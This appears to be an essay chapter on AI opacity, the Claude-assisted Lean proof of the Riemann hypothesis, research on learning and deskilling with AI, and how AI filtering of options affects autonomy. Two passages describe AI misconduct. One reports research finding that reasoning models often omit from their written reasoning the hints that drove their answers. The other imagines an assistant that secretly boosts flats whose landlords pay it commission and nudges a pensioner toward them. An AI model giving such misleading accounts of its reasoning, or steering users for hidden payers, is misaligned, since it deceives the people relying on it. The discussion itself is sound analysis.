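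The benefit of an opaque model is less clear in car insurance. A more accurate model lets the insurer charge each driver closer to what she is likely to cost, so careful drivers pay less and others pay more, while the insurer may keep part of the benefit. The model may also not need to be opaque. Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for data such as ages and past claims, models simple enough to read are often just as accurate. One of her examples uses a few short rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It does about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts have used. Where a readable model does as well, the balance premise is easy to defend, because people judged by an opaque one lose an explanation and gain nothing.

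### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a harder case, because mathematicians want to know why a statement is true as well as whether it is. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below any given size can differ from the expected number. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with its language model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code contained around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no explanatory comments.

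Checking the proof took a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the maintainers of the language and its shared library declared "full confidence" in the proof, after several independently written programs had accepted it and the maintainers had confirmed that it proved the right statement. Mathematicians thus knew, on excellent grounds, that the hypothesis was true before any of them could explain why. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of computer-checked mathematics: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Maier noted on 23 November that nobody could explain the whole proof, including Alpöge, who wrote that he had yet to master large parts of it.

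A prose version existed, but Alpöge chose not to publish it. He first said it was over 250,000 pages long, then said that this was a joke and that it was about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. By contrast, when OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September, it posted a conventional proof for human readers alongside the Lean code, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026).

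None of Burrell's sources of opacity quite fits this proof. Anyone can download the code, experts can read Lean, and the proof is a chain of logical steps rather than a trained model. Each line is as clear as mathematics can be, but there are too many for people to understand the proof as a whole. This shows that people can inspect every part of something and still not understand it.

Mathematicians began trying to understand the proof almost at once. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in what McBurnett puts at about 300,000 lines, less than a fiftieth of the original length. Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate limits certain sums over primes. Standard analysis then shows that a counterexample to the hypothesis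 on one side of the critical line would break that limit, and a symmetry rules out counterexamples on the other side.

The readable accounts also stop at the hard estimate. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026) gives a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* and says that it does not derive the remaining arithmetic bound. Jimmie Adriazola's 73-page account, which McBurnett also describes, lists the steps it takes on trust. So two weeks after the announcement, people could follow the outline of the proof, but these guides still relied on the computer for its core.

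More of the proof will probably become clear. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the argument seems so far to rely only on familiar kinds of mathematics. Mathematicians also want to understand it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it.

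The episode gives the opacity premise less support than it first seems to. Nobody understood on 19 November why the hypothesis was true either, so the proof took no understanding away. It widened the gap between what mathematicians know and what they understand by adding to what they know. They can also use the result before they understand why it is true. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that they had already proved hundreds of theorems that depend on the hypothesis.

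Understanding could still suffer later if proofs arrive faster than anyone can absorb them. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, expects "an era of proof abundance" and wants his profession to give more credit for digesting proofs. He thinks the most valuable stage is when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". That stage may not happen if universities and journals keep rewarding whoever proves a result first.

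### AI that explains

People did much of that digestion with AI. The best reply to the whole argument is that a system that makes one thing harder to follow can make many others easier. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) is an interactive introduction that Claude Fable 5.2 produced at the request of Casey Dunn of Yale, eight days after the proof came out. It begins with a sum that readers could do by hand. The pensioner could ask for something simpler, or ask the same question five times without embarrassment. She could also photograph her policy and have an assistant explain each clause. Weber's passenger believed that he could learn how the streetcar worked if he wished, but in 1917 he would have had to find a physicist. AI makes that belief truer for many subjects.

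AI can also help people find mistakes. When Alessandro Masullo released a rival 940-page proof of the hypothesis, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements false as printed and showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.

The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to how much people actually understand. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write out how the devices worked, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Messeri and Crockett warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that scientists who rely on AI may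 have the same illusion, and believe they understand a phenomenon because a model predicts it well.

Fluent answers seem to encourage misplaced confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated how accurate a model's answers were when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. These findings are about trust in answers, though, and someone can trust an answer too much and still learn from the explanation.

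*Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) examined learning more directly. Across seven experiments with over 10,000 people, participants read about a topic using either a language model's summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice about it. Those who used summaries wrote sparser and less original advice, even when the available facts were the same. They also reported learning less deeply, so the summaries had not simply given them a false sense of understanding. However, the sparser advice may reflect less effort rather than less understanding.

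The results can be much better when the software makes people work. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in class and another with an AI tutor. The students learned more from the tutor, in less time, as measured by tests straight afterwards. Passing a test takes more than a feeling of understanding. But the researchers had written the tutor's instructions with care, supplied it with correct solutions and made it take students through problems a step at a time. Someone who asks a chatbot for a summary gets none of that. (Whether relying on AI also weakens people's own abilities, an objection that Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, takes seriously, is a further matter.)

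AI systems also explain the world better than they explain their own decisions. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models may do better, but a plausible explanation of a decision can still omit its cause.

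An assistant can therefore teach the pensioner a good deal about how insurers set prices. She can test what she has learned by predicting how much she would save by keeping her car in a garage, then asking for a quote. The assistant can't tell her why her own premium rose by £140, because it has never seen the insurer's model or her file, though it may still give a convincing reason. She needs the insurer to tell her about the accident in March.

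## Whether handing over mental work weakens understanding

The pensioner will spot the false accident only if she reads the insurer's letter. Suppose an assistant has read her post and drafted her replies for two years. She now finds a page of insurance terms hard to follow because she has become worse at reading such letters.

Cognitive outsourcing means handing a mental task to a tool or another person. People did this with shopping lists and accountants long before AI, and Plato had Socrates complain that writing would weaken memory. Whether it harms someone depends on what they do with the effort they save, which abilities they lose and how much they needed those abilities.

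### Saving thought for what matters

In 1911 the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote that civilisation advances as people become able to do more important things without thinking about them. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which require fresh horses and which an army should save for decisive moments. In *Toward an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), Danaher turns this into an argument for AI assistants:

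1. Mental work is difficult and limited, so time spent thinking about trivial matters leaves less for important ones.
2. It is good to have the time and ability to think about important things.
3. So it would be good to spend less mental work on trivial matters and more on important ones.
4. AI assistants reduce the mental work that people spend on trivial matters.
5. So it would be good to hand more mental tasks to AI assistants.

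If an assistant compares broadband tariffs for the pensioner, for example, she can give more thought to whether to move nearer her sister.

In his 2014 book *The Glass Cage*, the writer Nicholas Carr argues that the last step doesn't follow, because it assumes that people who save mental effort will go on to think about something important and will still be able to. Carr thinks mental abilities decline when people don't use them, so those who hand over enough small tasks will eventually struggle with big ones.

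The argument can also fail if her mind stays sharp but she spends the saved hour scrolling a feed. Some people do use AI to attempt more. Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, and 36.9% described doing work they couldn't do before. But Choudhuri had asked what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, which invites such answers, and 45% still described doing familiar work faster.

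### Experiments before chatbots

Carr's evidence, which Danaher summarises, comes from older psychology. In 1978 Slamecka and Graf reported that people remember something better if they had to produce it themselves, a finding psychologists call the generation effect. Someone who has to complete the pair "hot, c–" will tend to remember "cold" better than someone who only reads both words. Later studies found similar benefits for understanding and problem solving. Carr infers that a tool that spares people this effort will leave them remembering and understanding less.

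Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues tested this in 2006 with a version of the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river without anyone getting eaten. Some people used software that showed which moves the rules allowed, while others had to work this out for themselves. Those with the prompts were faster at first, but those without them eventually solved the puzzle more efficiently and made fewer wrong moves. Eight months later, the group without prompts also remembered better how to solve it.

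These experiments support only part of Carr's claim. They show that help can stop people from learning something new, but the people given prompts had never known how to solve the puzzle, so they had no skill to lose. A schoolchild who lets a chatbot do her algebra is in the same position, but the findings may not apply to a retired accountant who lets it do her tax return, because she already knows how.

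### The abacus and the calculator

Some tools leave people more capable after they put them down. The complexity scientist David Krakauer calls these complementary, and calls tools that replace a skill competitive. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Danaher describes Krakauer's worry that AI is adding mainly to the competitive kind. An abacus is complementary because practised users can eventually do sums by picturing the beads. A calculator is competitive because it gives the right answer without making its user any better at arithmetic, and she may get worse. (Krakauer also worries about people who let software recommend what to read or watch, which is more a matter of autonomy.)

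A simple test of the distinction is to take the tool away and see what the person can do. With a chatbot, the result depends on how the person used it. Suppose the pensioner wants to learn Italian before a holiday. She could use the chatbot like a calculator, by photographing each menu and reading the translation, or more like an abacus, by trying to order in Italian and asking it to correct her.

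A competitive tool may also require new skills. As Danaher points out, a person who multiplies on paper no longer has to hold every digit in her head, but she has to line up columns and carry numbers. Someone who programs with a chatbot writes less code, but has to get better at describing what she wants and judging the result. Krakauer's test would miss that improvement because it measures only what she can do without the tool.

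### Learning something new with AI

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested both kinds of use with nearly a thousand pupils. The trial ran over four ninety-minute maths sessions at a high school in Turkey, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a tutor version that gave hints but withheld the answer, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The rest had no AI.

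Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later test that everyone took unaided. Those with the tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same on the test. The ordinary chatbot therefore worked like Krakauer's calculator. The tutor avoided that harm but did not work like the abacus, because its users did no better alone than pupils who had practised without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have ranked the ordinary chatbot above no AI. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that pupils who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, much as people overrate their understanding of zips.

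*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in adults. In the better controlled of its two experiments on fractions, 585 people solved three easy problems alone and then eleven more, either with GPT-5 or without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three final problems. The AI group solved 71% of these, compared with 77% in the other group. Most of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%.

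People chose how to use the AI, so the results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. The 37 who said they had ignored the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% in the other group, although neither had help. Chance or differences between the people in each group must explain that gap, and may also explain part of the gap between hints and answers.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, and was not significantly faster at the tasks. Some people in that group spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant.

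Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by what they did:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
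| Started with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the programmers who worked without AI, while the other twelve averaged about 33%. The groups are tiny, and curious people may both ask more questions and learn more. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says the analysis doesn't show that these habits caused the scores. It also notes that the quiz came straight after the task, so the quiz didn't measure what people would remember a month later.

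AI can also improve learning. In the Harvard physics trial, students learned more from an AI tutor than from a class. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, cite preliminary evidence that people perform better later, without AI, if they have used it for feedback or studied its output as an example. One paper they cite reports that AI improved people's writing skill even though it reduced their effort. This counts against a simple reading of the generation effect, on which learning always requires more work, because a good example can keep a learner from practising the wrong thing.

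Most of these studies lasted a few hours or less, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why longer-term evidence is scarce. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only on a small scale, while companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people without showing what they learn. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, partly fills this gap by following 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a practice site that doesn't police AI use. Yao linked their records to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns are consistent with these contests selecting people who use AI to help them practise and screening out those who have it do the work for them, but Yao had to infer from the records how people used AI.

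### Losing a skill one already has

The most cited evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done over 2,000 of these examinations. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

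If AI caused the fall, about one patient in seventeen went home with an undetected adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. But the patients had changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and they did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before AI was introduced. This may mean that fewer of the new patients had adenomas.

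The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks they probably missed other differences. She points out that nobody reported how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which could greatly affect what they found. If busier doctors looked for less time, they may not have lost any skill.

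Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Their odds of finding one were 0.93 times as high as before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69. A modest decline is therefore still possible, but one as large as in the Polish study looks unlikely, at least on this slightly different measure. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

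The trial is less informative about trainees. They found more polyps while using AI. After they stopped using it, they found about as many as they had before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But every trainee used AI, so they might have improved more without it.

In a third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes this result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

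On this evidence, AI can clearly stop people from acquiring a skill, but it is much less clear that AI makes experts lose one. This fits the idea that thousands of earlier examinations protect a doctor's skill in a way that half an hour with Trio can't protect a programmer's. Even with AI, the doctors also kept practising by holding the camera and looking at the screen, unlike a retired accountant who never does another tax return.

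### When does losing a skill matter?

Danaher accepts that people who stop doing a task will probably get worse at it, but doubts that this is always bad for them. He gives the example of his household budgeting, which he found mind-numbing and repeatedly failed to keep up. His bank then began automatically sorting his expenses and suggesting ways to save. He no longer tries to track his spending in his head, and he saves more money every month. In his view, losing a skill is harmful only if the skill is valuable in itself, if the decline spreads to other abilities, or if the person may one day have to manage without the tool.

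Few people would say that adding up grocery bills is valuable in itself. A desire theorist would ask whether the person wants to keep doing it, and a hedonist whether she enjoys it. An objective list theorist might value reasoning and understanding even in someone who finds them tedious, but could still think that budgeting adds little. Danaher leaves the judgement partly to the individual and partly to social norms, and wants to keep reading philosophy himself.

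By this standard, the skill in the colonoscopy studies matters almost entirely for its results. If software found every adenoma, patients would lose nothing if doctors forgot how to find them, though some doctors might miss being good at it. Programming is a more mixed case, because many people write code for pleasure as well as money. If the pensioner is learning Italian because she loves the language, a perfect translation of the menu doesn't give her what she wanted.

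### Does the decline spread?

Carr's larger fear is that outsourcing small tasks will damage thinking in general. Cash and colleagues expect it to weaken the particular skills that people hand over, such as arithmetic, but think the basic abilities that many skills rely on, such as working memory, may be more resilient. Their reason is that people who train on memory or reasoning tasks mostly improve at those tasks alone, so losing practice at one skill may not do much harm to others.

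They acknowledge a gap in their argument. Schooling seems to raise basic abilities modestly, so a child who hands over her schoolwork to AI for ten years might lose more than an adult who hands over her bookkeeping. Nobody has yet been able to study children who have done this for that long.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, recorded electrical activity in people's brains while they wrote essays. Zhou summarises the result as lower neural engagement among those using ChatGPT than among those without AI. The study is often taken as evidence of a general decline, but Liu and colleagues class it with studies limited by small samples. It had 54 participants, and only 18 came back for a final session in which ChatGPT users wrote unaided.

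The more basic problem is that the recordings can't show whether using ChatGPT weakens the brain, because we would expect a brain to do less while a tool does part of the work. The final session was a better test, but people who had been using ChatGPT were then writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had already done so three times. To show a general decline, researchers would need to find that people who had used ChatGPT for essays later did worse at something else.

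The results on persistence are more worrying, because someone who gives up easily on one kind of task may do so on any other. In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had just lost access to the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group. In the second, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also report lower persistence in a reading experiment. But in the fractions experiments, the researchers tested people minutes after taking the AI away, on the kind of problem it had just been solving for them. Some participants may have been annoyed at losing it, and they had no money at stake.

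Danaher considers another way decline could spread, in which outsourcing could add to the damage that distraction from phones and feeds already does. He cites research by Clifford Nass suggesting that people who are constantly distracted find it harder to concentrate when they need to. But adults' scores on the d2 test of concentration rose between 1990 and 2021, so at least the claim that distraction has already damaged concentration looks doubtful for adults in general.

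### If the tool fails

Danaher thinks the risk of being stuck when a tool fails is seldom a good reason to keep a skill, because people are now rarely cut off from their devices and could waste a lot of effort preparing for it. He would consider both how likely a breakdown is and how much harm it would do. A traveller who can't read a map loses an hour when her phone dies, but a patient could suffer much greater harm if the doctor can't find an adenoma while the software is down.

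But a tool can also give a wrong answer while working normally, and noticing the error takes some of the skill that people handed over. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how. A company that hires only people who learned with AI may therefore have trouble checking what its AI writes. This worry shrinks as the systems make fewer mistakes, and checking may take less skill than doing the work, just as an editor who can't write a good novel can still recognise a bad one.

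The assistant that reads the pensioner's post may have far more insurance expertise than she does and still overlook the accident in March. To catch that mistake, she has to keep reading the letters herself, or at least ask what the insurer has recorded about her.

### Danaher's rule

A lost skill also has to be weighed against what outsourcing makes possible. Danaher draws on work by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, who argue that being short of money or time takes up so much thought that people do worse at other things. A single mother who is behind on her rent may have little attention left for a long benefits form. If an assistant fills it in, she may get the money and some room to think. Danaher is applying Whitehead's argument to the people with the least thought to spare, but he presents this as a potential benefit of AI, not an experimental finding.

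He thinks people should probably avoid AI assistance when the task is valuable in itself, the resulting decline is likely to be widespread, and the practical benefits are slight. By "widespread" he partly means how large a place the task has in the person's life. Outside such cases, he thinks, people can easily exaggerate the harm.

The rule works well when adults apply it to chores. It gives the pensioner no reason to compare broadband tariffs by hand, but she still has one to write to her sister herself if she values working out what to say, writes to friends most days and has plenty of time.

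The rule works less well for the pupils in Turkey. Many of them probably saw no value in algebra for its own sake, so the rule would give them no reason to avoid the ordinary chatbot. Yet the chatbot's answers were of almost no use to them, because the only point of solving practice problems is to learn to solve others. If a learner gains little from handing over the work and will need the skill later, she has reason enough to do the work herself, or to use an AI that makes her do it.

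## What autonomy requires and what filtering options does to it

A person can keep all her skills and still lose much of her say over her life if software selects her options. Suppose the pensioner asks an assistant to find her a flat to rent near her sister. She can still read a lease and add up the bills, but the assistant determines which flats she hears about. This affects her autonomy, or how far she is the author of her own life.

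### Two accounts of autonomy

Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, takes his account of autonomy from Joseph Raz, who set out three conditions in 1986:

1. **Rationality.** The person can form fairly complex plans and work out how to achieve them.
2. **Adequate options.** She has a good enough range of things to choose from.
3. **Independence.** Nobody coerces or manipulates her.

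Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously* describes the conditions for autonomy as conditions on the person, on her circumstances and on her relation to others. When she meets all three, it is reasonable to ask her what she has made of her life.

Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit shows why having adequate options is a separate condition of autonomy. In the version Wall discusses in *Autonomy and Options*, nobody pushed or tricked the man, and his mind works perfectly well. He still can't lead his life on his own terms, because he has only trivial choices left.

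In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt looks instead at the person's desires. People want things, and they also want to have some desires and not others. Frankfurt's example, as described in course notes from Pomona College, is an unwilling addict who wants the drug but wishes that this desire did not move him to act. When he takes the drug, he does what he wants and yet acts against his own will. On this account, a person is free when the desires that move her are the ones she wants to be moved by. Later philosophers have used this agreement between desires as a test of autonomy.

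The accounts can disagree. If the man in the pit wants only to sleep, and is glad that he wants it, his desires are in harmony, but he lacks adequate options. The pensioner on her video feed has adequate options that evening, but her desires conflict, because she would rather not act on the one that keeps her watching. Even harmony isn't quite enough for Frankfurt, who thought a person could feel unfree if she realised that the match between her desires was "only a happy chance" and not her own doing.

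Raz's conditions also leave open how much of each a person needs. Danaher says they could be thresholds, so that anyone with enough of each is autonomous, or matters of degree, so that a person becomes more autonomous as she plans better, gains options and faces less interference. He prefers degrees, up to a point of diminishing returns. If five decent flats are an adequate range, then on the threshold reading an assistant that hides 295 others still leaves the pensioner enough options. On the degree reading, she loses a little autonomy whenever it hides a flat she would have considered seriously.

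People may also give up some of one condition of autonomy to get more of another. Danaher wrote his chapter while using an app that kept him away from other apps. He accepted this outside constraint because his own distractibility was a bigger obstacle to what he wanted to do.

### From 300 flats to one

Option filtering means deciding which of the available options a person sees, and in what order. It usually happens in stages, and each stage leaves them less to decide. The numbers in this example are invented.

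1. **Gathering.** The assistant collects 300 flats from the listings sites it can search. It misses a flat whose owner advertises only in a shop window.
2. **Excluding.** It drops every flat that costs over £750 a month, is more than fifteen minutes' walk from her sister or has stairs and no lift. Forty remain.
3. **Ranking.** It gives each of the forty a score.
4. **Showing.** It shows her the top five.
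5. **Preselecting.** It labels one of them "best match" and fills in a form to request a viewing, so that she only has to press a button.
6. **Choosing.** It requests the viewing itself and tells her she can cancel before six o'clock.

The last stage reverses what happens if she does nothing. Until then, if she forgets about it, she has no viewing, whereas now she has one on Thursday. That hardly matters for a viewing, but it would matter a great deal for a deposit. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* is also most critical of technology that acts in people's place, because people learn to deliberate well by doing it.

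Suppose the score starts at 100 and loses one point for each minute's walk and one for each £10 of rent above £600. A rival assistant uses the same score but adds 15 points if the landlord pays it a commission.

| Flat | Walk (minutes) | Rent (£ a month) | Landlord pays? | Score on her criteria | Score with commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 650 | No | 90 | 90 |
| B | 8 | 640 | Yes | 88 | 103 |
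| C | 6 | 680 | No | 86 | 86 |
| D | 10 | 660 | No | 84 | 84 |
| E | 7 | 710 | No | 82 | 82 |
| F | 12 | 680 | Yes | 80 | 95 |
| G | 9 | 730 | Yes | 78 | 93 |
| H | 14 | 700 | Yes | 76 | 91 |

The assistant that follows her criteria shows her flats A, B, C, D and E, while the other assistant shows her B, F, G, H and A. The remaining 32 flats score too low to make either list.

To the pensioner, the lists look much the same. Each has five flats that meet all her conditions. On the rival's list, the average walk is about ten minutes instead of seven, and the average rent is £12 higher. Nothing on that list is false, and the only evidence against it is flats C, D and E, which she never sees.

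The harm may be slight. If she takes the top flat from each list, the rival's flat adds three minutes to her walk and saves her £10 a month. The assistant that follows her criteria doesn't match her wishes perfectly either. She asked for somewhere close and cheap, but she never said that a minute's walk was worth £10 of rent. Someone at the company chose that figure, or the software generated it.

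### The case against filters

In his paper on AI assistants, Danaher sets out an argument that he goes on to question. Autonomy and responsibility are essential to meaning, happiness and self-fulfilment, widespread use of AI assistants undermines them, and so it undermines the rest. Applied to filters, and with the gains taken into account, the argument needs these premises:

1. **Value premise.** Autonomy is part of a good life, or a condition for one.
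2. **Filtering premise.** Filters make people less rational, leave them without adequate options or make them less independent.
3. **Balance premise.** The time that filters save and the good matches they find do not make up for this.

Wall accepts a strong form of the value premise, that autonomy is good for a person whether or not she cares about it, though it is only one good among several. Wall also thinks autonomy belongs to a whole life, or a long stretch of one, more than to single decisions. If so, one filtered list of flats can hardly damage a person's autonomy, but finding her home, news and friends through such lists for thirty years might.

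Danaher mostly dismisses the threat to rationality, since an assistant is useful only to someone who already has goals. He sees a possible exception if the assistant makes one recommendation at a time and the user always follows it without knowing why. Even then, the user may have a good reason to defer, such as good results from earlier suggestions. He thinks the problem becomes serious only when the user defers so automatically that she no longer considers whether to. The threat would be larger if people lost skills, as Carr fears, but the evidence that this happens to experienced adults is weak.

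### Lotus eaters and barbed wire

Krakauer, who contrasted the abacus with the calculator, worries more about options. In Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), he compares algorithmic recommendations to the lotus in the *Odyssey*, which makes the sailors who eat it stop caring about home. He fears that these recommendations sap "our ability to explore options and exercise judgment".

His comparison is really about desires. The sailors still have their ships and could leave, but the lotus has stopped them wanting to. They are a hard case for Frankfurt's account because they may be happy to want nothing but lotus. To explain what has gone wrong, we have to ask how they came to be content. The rescue is awkward too, because Odysseus is the only person in the episode who coerces anyone, and he does so by forcing the weeping sailors back to the ships.

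Evgeny Morozov, a critic of technology, worried more about limits people can't see. In *The Real Privacy Problem* (MIT Technology Review, 2013), he described the "invisible barbed wire" that big data puts around people's lives. The space inside looks pleasant, but people didn't choose it and can't extend it. They don't notice the wire because they believe they can go anywhere.

The commission list fits this image well, because the pensioner has no reason to look for flat C. But if she knew about the wire, she could easily step over it by opening another listings site. Telling her about the commission might therefore solve much of the problem, whereas telling the sailors what was in the lotus would probably not have helped them.

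### Too many options

Filters also make options usable. At two minutes per listing, the pensioner would need ten hours to get through 300. Danaher imagines Netflix offering ten million films in random order, and a viewer who can't settle on one, like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equally good piles of hay.

The psychologist Barry Schwartz calls this the paradox of choice. More options make people better off up to a point, after which they may get stuck or regret whatever they choose. Danaher describes the evidence as mixed, citing a 2010 review by Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd. Some studies found that having many options seriously impairs people's ability to decide, while others found a more modest effect. People can often avoid getting stuck by using a rule of thumb, such as ignoring any flat without a photograph, but applying the rule also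 takes effort. Even someone who decides easily would benefit from a filter that saves ten hours of reading.

Having more options does not always make people more autonomous. Wall points out that some options entice people away from their own plans, and that people also need options they think worth pursuing. An assistant that leaves out damp flats takes away nothing the pensioner needs. Raz went further and held that bad options do not matter to the value of autonomy, a claim *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* considers too strong.

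A filter can still narrow someone's life by applying old criteria for too long. Wall thinks people have an interest in encountering new possibilities that might change their plans. The pensioner ruled out stairs before she had seen anything. She might have put up with one flight for a view of the harbour, but she won't find out if her list leaves out every place with stairs.

On the whole, a filter that follows her criteria gives her a better range of options than she could find alone, so in her case the filtering premise is false as a claim about options. Even the commission list probably leaves her with enough options. If that list wrongs her, it does so by making her less independent.

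### Steering one person at a time

Danaher thinks independence is the condition most at risk, because these tools belong to their makers as well as their users. The company keeps monitoring and changing the assistant after the pensioner has learned to trust it.

Open threats are the clearest violation of autonomy, but an offer can also become one. Some insurers already give better deals to drivers who let an app track them. At first this gives drivers an extra option. Once most careful drivers have accepted, the insurer may treat those who refuse as bad risks and charge them more. Danaher argues that the offer has then become coercive, although nobody intended a threat.

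A company can also influence people through the way it presents their options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the idea of a "nudge", such as a canteen putting fruit at eye level to encourage people to take it while still offering cake. The regulation scholar Karen Yeung coined "hypernudging" for nudges that software tailors to one person and keeps updating as it learns about them. An assistant might learn that the pensioner looks at flats after phoning her sister, and that pictures of gardens prompt her to ask for a viewing. It might then show her a paying landlord's garden on Sunday evening and, if she ignores that, his kitchen on Tuesday.

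In his paper on AI assistants, Danaher says that hypernudging differs from ordinary nudging in degree, not in kind, and that it tends towards giving people what they like, but in his 2019 chapter he calls it a distinctively algorithmic way of undermining autonomy. Much depends on whose purposes hypernudging serves. A good letting agent also learns that a client loves gardens and uses this to find her one, whereas the commission assistant uses the same knowledge to sell her flat H. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, which is disputed, and how well it works has to be measured in experiments.

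An important difference seems to be that everyone in the canteen sees the same shelf, so they can discuss it and complain together. The company would show the pensioner and her sister different flats, at different times, with different pictures, and neither could tell from her own screen what it was doing to the other.

### Can a benevolent filter dominate?

Suppose the assistant takes no commission and follows her criteria exactly. The company could still change the ranking without telling her. Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) think such power can make people unfree even if nobody uses it. They use "domination" to mean being subject to another's power to interfere at will.

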